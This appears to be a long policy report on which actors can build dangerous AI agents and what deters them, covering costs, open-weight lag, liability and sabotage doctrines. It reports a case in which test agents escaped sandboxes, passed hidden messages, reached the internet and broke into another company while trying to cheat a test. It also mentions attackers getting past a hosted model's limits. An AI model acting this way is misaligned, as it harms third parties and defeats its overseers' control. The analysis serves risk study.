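Hegseth's January memo shows why the department was in a hurry. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend. He wanted the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also launched a project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

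Approving every step can take too long in combat. A drone flying at 150 km/h covers two kilometres in 48 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, there is time for only four shots, too few to stop twenty drones arriving together. An agent that can fire without approval might stop all of them, but it might also shoot down a friendly aircraft before anyone could intervene.

Fear of a rival adds to this pressure. An army can gain an advantage if it alone drops its approval steps, and may fall behind if only its rival does. Both sides may therefore drop them, even though both would be safer keeping them. This reasoning assumes that the faster agent wins, which may not be true if it often attacks the wrong targets.

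People also cite foreign rivals to support opposite policies. Amodei mentions autocratic adversaries to explain why Anthropic works with the military at all. The former officials argued that excluding Anthropic could leave the United States with weaker AI in its competition with China.

China's armed forces are trying to buy similar technology. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters reported a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and an earlier tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support missions on its own. These tenders and the product launch are better evidence of what China's military wants than of what it has in service.

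No Chinese developer is known to have refused its military as Anthropic did, but the military may not need to ask, since it can run and retrain DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's help. A Chinese company that did object would probably have little chance against its government in court. Some firms that the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies used Claude until Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei says the cutoff cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

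### Why commanders want an agent that obeys

An army could delete all of a supplier's restrictions from its contracts and still keep human control, for example by requiring an officer to approve each strike. Commanders have good reason to keep that control, because an agent that misunderstands an order could kill their own soldiers or start a fight they were trying to avoid.

The department objected to Claude because it feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeal hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". This concern helps the department's case for choosing another supplier, but it also supports Amodei's point about weapons, because a model that cannot be relied on to follow orders in battle should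 not choose targets alone.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions, according to OpenAI's contract. But the department wrote that directive and can change it. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* explains that he also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. There is no public evidence that the board has loosened the rules on weapons. If suppliers give up their own terms, though, the department could remove an approval step that only its own policy requires without anyone else's consent.

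## Which of these actors can reach dangerous capability levels

The Pentagon can drop an approval step with a memo, but it still needs a company to supply the model. Nearly every builder in the cases so far also relied on a model someone else trained. The capability of the agents each can build therefore depends on what it costs to rent, run or train a model, and on how soon the best models become free to download.

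There is no agreed test for when an agent could cause mass harm or resist being stopped. Most public measurements concern hacking, because testers can measure how far an agent gets into a network. Hacking ability is an imperfect guide to other dangers, because a hacking agent needs only computers, while someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and materials.

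### What each kind of building costs

A scaffold around a rented model costs about as much to run as a low-paid employee. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which splits the work among many sub-agents and checks their findings. A version running on GPT-5 cost $18.21 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, and scored higher than five of the ten people, though it beat one of them by only 53.2 points to 53.0.

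The cheap agent was about average. A second version, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, beat nine of the ten, but it cost $59 an hour, as much as a person.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 beat only two of the professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and none in an older research scaffold. Claude Code refused the task, although the same Claude model did it in ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS, so anyone can download it.

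The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The agents also reported more false findings than the people did, for example by mistaking a failed login for a successful one. But these were 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at hacking.

Running an open-weight model can be cheaper still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

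These prices are per attempt, and GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through on average before getting stuck. The $5,000 that a lone criminal reportedly spent on attacking websites would buy about 4,200 attempts with DeepSeek's model. That many attempts would help if the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, but not if it can't get past a certain step.

Removing an open-weight model's restrictions may take no effort, because there are often few to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers simply asked again.

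Training a model is where costs start to exclude people. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model, well short of the frontier, for $8–14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips or $19–32 million on older ones. A successful startup could afford that too.

A frontier model costs far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that this year's frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects a cost of $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which the paper treats as the basic unit for such work, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of electricity. Some of these figures are rough and come from a consultancy, but Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown about tenfold since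 GPT-4 in 2023.

Even these figures can understate the cost of building a model, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that final runs used less than half of the research computing power at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### How long the frontier stays ahead

Someone who can't afford to train a frontier model can wait for a similar one to be released for free. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day since January, its researchers measured how long it had been since the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as having caught up.

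The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, which a comparison of published scores can't include.

AISI looked only at hacking and in July found that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, which had no active defenders. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results, so they don't show how far open models lag in biology, for example.

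By October the gap in hacking ability no longer seemed to be narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch used a different method from AISI, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened.

A few months may sound short, but their importance depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, doubles every d months. A model that is L months behind can then manage tasks that are shorter by a factor of

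2^(L/d)

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months, and AISI later revised it to 4.7 months. With the revised figure, a four-month lag puts open models behind closed ones by a factor of 1.8, and a seven-month lag by a factor of 2.8. If the best closed model could complete a 20-hour attack, the best open model could complete one of 7 to 11 hours. With the older doubling time, the factor would be only 1.4 to 1.8, so the same lag leaves open models further behind when progress is faster.

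The gap is probably larger now, because the newest closed models have improved faster than the trend. AISI says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, show some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Epoch AI also considers Mythos Preview a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. AISI says it can't predict from its measurements whether open models will make the same jump.

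Other tests are consistent with this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which outperformed GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It also helped develop attacks without refusing.

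An open model that lags behind the leading models can still do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a hobbyist could afford.

### Whether AI can help small groups train their own

If AI can do research, a small group might use it to find much cheaper ways of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that matching a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than $10 million in 2026. If the cost fell from $40 million to $5 million over those three years, it halved every year. At that rate, the cost of training a $300 million model would take almost five years to fall to $10 million. If AI research assistants made costs fall twice as fast, it would still take about two and a half years.

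A group that wants a model of that quality would do much better to wait about half a year and download one. Cheaper training therefore matters mainly if companies stop publishing weights. In that case, small groups would still catch up, but it would take them years instead of months.

Developers who follow the leaders can build capable models with surprisingly little computing power. In Epoch AI's table of models, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi might do worse on private tests. Kimi's developers could also learn from existing models, which a developer trying to get ahead of everyone cannot do.

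Small groups still lack the computing power to reach the frontier. An AI assistant may suggest many good ways to improve a model, but testing them requires chips, and the leading developers have far more chips as well as better assistants. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months. Governments can also restrict the supply of chips, since one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

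Small groups can more realistically improve the scaffold around an existing model than build a new model. When ARTEMIS missed four weaknesses that people had found, Lin and colleagues gave it hints, and it then found each of them at least once. It had the technical skill but needed help working out where to look. A better scaffold, or retraining on one kind of attack, might correct that at a small fraction of the cost of a new model.

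The actors therefore differ less in what they can do today than in whom they depend on:

| Actor | Most demanding kind of building so far | What could take them further |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Scaffolds around rented models | Better open-weight models, some of which run on a home computer |
| Startups | Scaffolds, and retrained open-weight models in Manus's case | Investors' money, enough for a usable model of their own |
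| Accelerationists | A scaffold with a wallet, in Wen's case | A rich backer, or a job at a frontier developer |
| Criminals | Scaffolds around rented, stolen or free models | Better open-weight models |
| State hackers | Scaffolds around rented or free models | Models that their government builds, buys or steals |
| Governments | Buying frontier models | In the United States and China, control over companies that train at or near the frontier |
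| Frontier developers | Training frontier models | More chips and electricity |

A frontier developer will almost certainly be the first to have an agent at a dangerous capability level. The American and Chinese governments could have one soon afterwards, since they can buy from such companies or put pressure on them. Hobbyists, criminals and most startups will have to wait until somebody releases the weights of a comparable model, unless they can get around the limits on a hosted one. The hacking group GTG-1002 did this with Claude, but a hosted model's owner can eventually close the account.

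Theft could suddenly change this order. A state whose hackers copied a frontier model's weights would avoid the cost of training and need only enough chips to run it.

### A few developers or many users

People disagree about whether the actors at the bottom of that table are so much more important than the others that policy should focus on them.

In an online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, Asya Bergal described a worrying future in which a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anybody can build a safe one. She thought this would be more likely if safety is hard to achieve, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations can't keep their software secret. She also considered a case in which a safe AGI comes first but can't protect people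 from the unsafe ones that follow.

One reply was that this future would probably never arrive, because a few people will be able to build an AGI before many can, and one of those few probably will. Things would then quickly become much better or much worse, before the many could affect the outcome. Another participant doubted that the few would go ahead so readily. If each able actor had only a 1% chance of building an unsafe AGI, it might take about a hundred of them before one did, by the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

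A third participant thought weaker systems could matter because there would be so many of them. If one AI cost $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse ones cost $100 million each, and a million even worse ones cost $10,000 each, people would be spending $10 billion at each level, and the best system would account for only a third of the total. He added that this doesn't hold if copies are cheap compared with development, because people can then run the best system in large numbers too. Today's costs look much closer to that second case. A frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but AISI paid about $85 for a long attempt at a simulated attack. That favours whoever has the best model, as long as they control who can use it.

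The disagreement is largely about defence. The few leading actors are all that matter only if their head start is long enough to protect everybody else. AISI says defenders with access to the best closed models can use this lag to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

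People who worry about many actors reaching dangerous capability levels expect defenders to adapt too slowly. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. If frontier developers have a six-month head start and a hospital takes a year to replace an old system, the hospital remains exposed for six months, however well the developers used their lead. Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the weakness, as the Firefox result shows.

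*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and he agrees with them. The lag that AISI and Epoch AI measured suggests he is too pessimistic, at least about the newest abilities.

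The best argument for worrying about the many actors who could use a published model is that nobody can recall it, whereas a company that discovers a danger in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw it. Still, defences can improve while a published model stays the same. An agent that breaks into thousands of companies this year may find few openings in five years, even with a better scaffold. This is little comfort where one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, or where defences hardly improve.

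Frontier developers and the two leading AI states largely determine when a dangerous agent first exists. How many other people can run one, and how often they do, depends on whether someone publishes a comparable model before the slowest defenders are ready. This has arguably already happened with models capable of ordinary cybercrime, but it doesn't seem to have happened yet with models capable of mass harm.

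### When OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face

The case for relying on the few also assumes that they can control their own agents, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

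During training in May, some agents that should have been working alone started leaving one another messages in an internal system and found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both that month, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand their significance. While repairing the system, they wiped the agents' message board without realising what it was, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

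On 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

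The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the test would also check how they got it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

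OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. To learn how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, because the developer learns little if the model refuses. Cautious developers therefore have their own reason to run less restricted agents, and they run them on the most capable models in existence. In this case, the sandbox was the main remaining limit, and it failed.

It is less clear whether these agents had reached a dangerous capability level. They did more than their developer thought they could, and they harmed another company. But nobody was knowingly trying to stop them until 19 July, so the episode is weak evidence about whether they could have resisted being stopped. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began shutting down the tests, and it later locked away the research model's weights.

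Most of the details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. Its account is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated and published 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the missed warnings in May and the week before OpenAI's alarm.

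The agents that went furthest in the incident came from a frontier developer, which supports concentrating on the few developers at the frontier. But the incident also weakens that case, because these developers were supposed to give others time to prepare for harm, and one that can't contain its own agents may cause that harm itself. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which gave the company a reason to value open models.

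Other people may soon be able to do deliberately what OpenAI's agents did by accident. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton says to expect attackers to use groups of agents this way on purpose. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. If they trail by four to seven months from July, that would happen between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because the research model had never been released and may have been ahead of anything the public could use. Nobody could cut off access to an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded, the way OpenAI could with its own model after a week of damage.

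## What could deter each of them

Once people can run a dangerous agent on their own machines, nobody else can easily switch it off, so it is better to discourage them from building one. Deterrence by punishment makes builders worse off afterwards, even if the agent does what they wanted. Deterrence by denial makes the agent less likely to achieve anything. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives only its author's view, gives military examples of both: threatening an invader with economic sanctions is punishment, and arming the country it might invade is denial.

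A person who weighs the consequences will hold back if

sG < qC

where s is the chance of success, G the gain from success, q the chance of arrest or exposure, and C what that would cost. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing $10,000 and a 5% chance of an arrest that would cost them $60,000. The expected gain is $5,000 and the expected cost is $3,000, so the theft looks worthwhile. Doubling either the chance of arrest or the penalty would raise the expected cost to $6,000 and deter the thief. Better locks that halved the chance of success would also work, by cutting the expected gain to $2,500.

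A higher chance of arrest deters crime better than a harsher penalty. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found far more consistent evidence for the effect of certainty than for the effect of severity. The evidence on certainty is mostly about the chance of arrest, and some of the best of it comes from putting more police in high-crime areas. Lengthening already long prison sentences seems to add little. Much of this research concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary, so applying it to programmers, companies and governments involves some guesswork.

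### Hobbyists and default settings

A threat deters only people who think they might be doing something wrong. The operator of MJ Rathbun set up the agent to fix scientific software and probably never considered what consequences they might face if it attacked a stranger. The operator also remained anonymous. A victim could ask a court to make a website or model provider identify the operator, but few people would pay a lawyer to do that over a blog post.

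Safer default settings work without threatening anyone, because most people don't change them. When American employers began enrolling workers in pension plans automatically, many more workers joined, although anyone could opt out. Suppose 100,000 people install a scaffold that lets agents publish posts without asking, and only 5% would have turned that feature on themselves. If it were off by default, 5,000 agents would still publish without approval, including those of anyone who, like the owner of ChaosGPT, deliberately removed the approval steps. Defaults therefore reduce harm from neglect, which probably causes most of the harm from hobbyists' agents, but do little to prevent malicious use.

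Closing a misbehaving agent's accounts is a mild punishment, but it can be quick and fairly certain if somebody is monitoring them. It barely affects an owner who can open another account in five minutes, but matters more if the account holds years of their email or code. Owners can also spread an agent's work across several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. There seems to be no research on whether account closures make hobbyists more careful.

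### California's suit against OpenAI

Companies are much easier to find. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that this conduct broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

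KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. These were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, a Turkish report, partly supports this objection, saying that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models but that this is the first suit of its kind by an American state. If several companies do the same thing and only one is sued, the others may decide the risk is worth taking.

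California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting every person who saw a misleading statement could make the total far larger. The state's other demands are more threatening. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

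California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI even though the state had financial reasons to leave it alone, which gives other AI companies more reason to take the threat of a suit seriously. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

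The suit is good evidence that a government can reach a developer with offices and assets, but whether it will deter anyone is not yet known. OpenAI said in October that it had already strengthened its safeguards, so the break-in or the publicity around it may have been enough to change the company's behaviour.

### Startups with less to lose

Liability deters most startups less than it deters OpenAI, because they have much less money to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but a startup with $5 million in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is at most $50,000. It has no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a safeguard that would eliminate the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the damage would charge more for an agent without safeguards.

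Suing the people in charge might also deter them, because a founder whose company owns almost nothing may still have personal assets to lose. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that personally names OpenAI's chief executive alongside the company, though that case concerns harm to ChatGPT users rather than autonomous agents.

Investors and customers can act faster than courts. A startup's investors could lose their whole stake in a lawsuit, so they have a reason to ask about safeguards before investing more. Large customers can refuse to sign a contract, though they care mostly about their own data. Governments can still reach a startup that moves abroad. Beijing ordered Manus to undo its sale to Meta after the founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

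### Accelerationists

People who act on conviction are harder to deter. If an engineer believes, as Andreessen does, that delaying AI will lead to deaths, hardly any fine will outweigh the lives they expect to save by going ahead. Threats may even strengthen the belief. Verdon and his friends bonded over mocking people who want to control others, and a prosecution would seem to prove them right.

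Argument may work better, because it can change what the engineer expects to gain. Someone who wants to help people has no reason to release an unrestricted agent once they think it will hurt people. The argument probably needs to come from somebody they respect. There is no sign that Buterin's objections changed Wen's plans, though Buterin seemed like a good person to persuade him because Automaton uses the cryptocurrency network that Buterin co-founded. Arguing that an agent will hurt people also won't persuade someone who wants AI to replace humanity whether or not people agree.

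Losing funding is a more practical obstacle. Wen ran up large credit card bills to keep his agents' servers running, and most believers would eventually need an investor, an employer or paying customers, any of whom could refuse to support an agent without limits. Automaton may no longer have a maintainer, but it isn't clear that money was the reason. A rich believer could pay for everything alone, but would also have more to lose in court.

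### Criminals at home and abroad

Police in Seoul caught all seven members of the South Korean ring within four months of opening their investigation. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the police used their own AI system to search evidence and the victims' logs. Police say they recovered all the stolen records that contained personal information, though copies could still exist.

The arrests show that using AI doesn't protect criminals who live within reach of the police and have to contact their victims. But the attacks went on for about nine months before a victim's complaint started the investigation. The case is also weak evidence of the overall chance of arrest, because nobody knows how many similar groups the police have missed. It is too early to know whether the arrests have discouraged anyone else.

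Whoever attacked the South Korean banks seems to have avoided arrest so far. The suspect in China's Guangdong province reportedly denies involvement. Logpresso, a Korean security company, said it had found evidence linking the suspect to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for money. China does not extradite its own citizens, so South Korea would need Chinese help to prosecute a Chinese culprit who stayed there. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was unfamiliar with the case but that Beijing cracked down on hacking.

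Criminals who travel are at greater risk of arrest. CoinGeek's *South Korea busts hackers in multi-million crypto heist* describes a 2025 case, unrelated to AI, in which South Korea brought an alleged ringleader, a Chinese citizen, over from Thailand. Police accused his group of stealing about $28 million from wealthy people.

A criminal who stays in a country that won't prosecute or extradite them has almost no chance of being arrested, so longer sentences make almost no difference. Denial still works, because installing security fixes quickly makes a break-in less likely to succeed and refusing to pay makes it less profitable, as the South Korean ring found.

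### Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI

State hackers also have little reason to fear arrest while they stay at home. Other countries can sanction their governments, but North Korea is already under so many sanctions that more would add little. Exposure didn't stop Chinese hacking either, since Vapor Panda attacked hundreds of organisations a year after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002. Better defences are probably the most reliable way to discourage such campaigns.

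A government that tried to dominate the world with AI would be a much greater danger. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals deter such an attempt by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang co-founded the AI company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and reply to critics. It has four steps:

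1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could let the only country that has it invent weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else. It might even neutralise their nuclear arsenals.
2. Rivals can't rely on that country's promises not to do this. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. Rivals have ways to interfere. They can corrupt the training of a model, hack data centres or bomb them. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain.
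4. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for superintelligence alone.

Disabling the project is denial, but the plan becomes punishment if the saboteur also attacks things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, discuss which projects are unacceptable, and allow inspections. They also suggest putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

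Governments might not know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers needed much less computing power than expected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win.

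Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real attempts at dominance are rare. Suppose they detect 90% of such attempts and wrongly report 5% of ordinary projects. If 20 out of 1,000 projects are real attempts, the spies would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about races is fair, but intelligence errors do more damage if governments have already decided to act on the intelligence they receive.

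It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people. According to MIRI, developers are approaching this gradually, so it may never be clear exactly when one of them crosses the line, and by the time others are sure it has, it could be too late to respond. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in AI companies' use of coding agents.

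Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But automated research, unlike a power grid failure, can go on inside a company's own data centres without outsiders noticing.

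A developer can also spread a project across many sites, or return to a saved copy of the model if someone corrupts its training. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that dispersing or protecting a project takes resources away from research, and that slowing a project is useful even if the project continues.

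MIRI doubts that a delay would discourage a country that expects to dominate the world. But dominance depends on a lead, and critics of MAIM have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. A six-month delay might let the country behind catch up, though it might not if the leader sabotaged its rival too. This happened in war games that MIRI describes, and both projects continued more slowly.

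The objection about escalation is harder to answer, because the worst sabotage would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to other kinds of sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a race would lead to conflict anyway, and that starting with small attacks gives both sides a chance to back down. AI Frontiers describes the opposite pressure, in which each government expects an attack and so wants to strike first.

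In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the proposal is to work if the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he presents as the chance of a slowdown of six months or more. By his definitions, though, the delay requires only the first two steps, so its chance should be 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The probabilities are personal guesses, and no country is known to have tried such a policy.

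Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, prefer alternatives that rely less on sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. This is also denial, but it doesn't require anyone to attack first. None of these proposals would stop a group like Vapor Panda, whose agents can run on models that already exist.

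### Model providers, cloud accounts and payments

Most hobbyists, criminals and state hackers need a model, a computer to run it on and a way to make or receive payments. The companies that provide these can refuse to serve an agent without knowing who built it or why.

A model provider's refusals, monitoring and account closures work less well when customers can switch providers or buy access through someone else. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, the bank attacker used models from several companies and probably reached one of them through a reseller.

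These controls do not work on a downloaded model, because its developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so model providers can control access to a new ability for only about that long.

Cloud companies can still refuse to run a downloaded model. The largest models need expensive hardware that many users have to rent, so a cloud company that notices an attack can close the account. But cloud companies can't easily tell what a customer is doing without reading private data, and some do little to check their customers. They also can't control small models run on home computers, though these are less capable.

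Payment controls are most useful against people who want money. After the Binance theft, the exchange said it had frozen or intercepted nearly half of what the thieves took. A spy with a government budget, or someone who only wants to cause damage, needs the banking system less. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can also avoid many identity checks.

Several weak barriers can add up to a stronger one. If model providers, cloud companies and payment services each independently stopped half of all harmful agents, one in eight would get past all three. Using a downloaded model would raise this to one in four, because the model provider could no longer intervene. The real protection is probably weaker, because people who are good at avoiding one barrier tend to be good at avoiding the others.

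The people and organisations an agent might harm can also protect themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have argued for distributing AI widely while society becomes better able to withstand its harms. They compared this to making driving safer with better roads and seat belts. But making cars much safer took decades, and people defending themselves against a new hacking ability may have only months.

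### The actors compared

The table includes frontier developers because OpenAI's agents caused one of the most serious incidents. The evidence column refers to what deters each actor.

| Actor | Main motive | What it can build | What deters it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Curiosity, convenience and fun | Scaffolds around rented or free models | Safe defaults and, to a lesser degree, account closures | Weak for agents, but good evidence from other fields that defaults work |
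| Startups | Revenue and growth | Scaffolds, retrained models and sometimes a modest model of their own | Liability if they have assets, and demands from investors and large customers | Moderate for customers' demands, weak for liability |
| Accelerationists | Belief in faster progress or in AI as humanity's successor | Mostly scaffolds, unless they have a rich backer or work for a frontier developer | Possibly argument or loss of funding | Very weak, with Wen as the only clear case |
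| Criminals | Money | Scaffolds around rented, stolen or free models | A high chance of arrest at home, and better defences everywhere | Good for ordinary crime, but only one set of arrests in the AI cases here |
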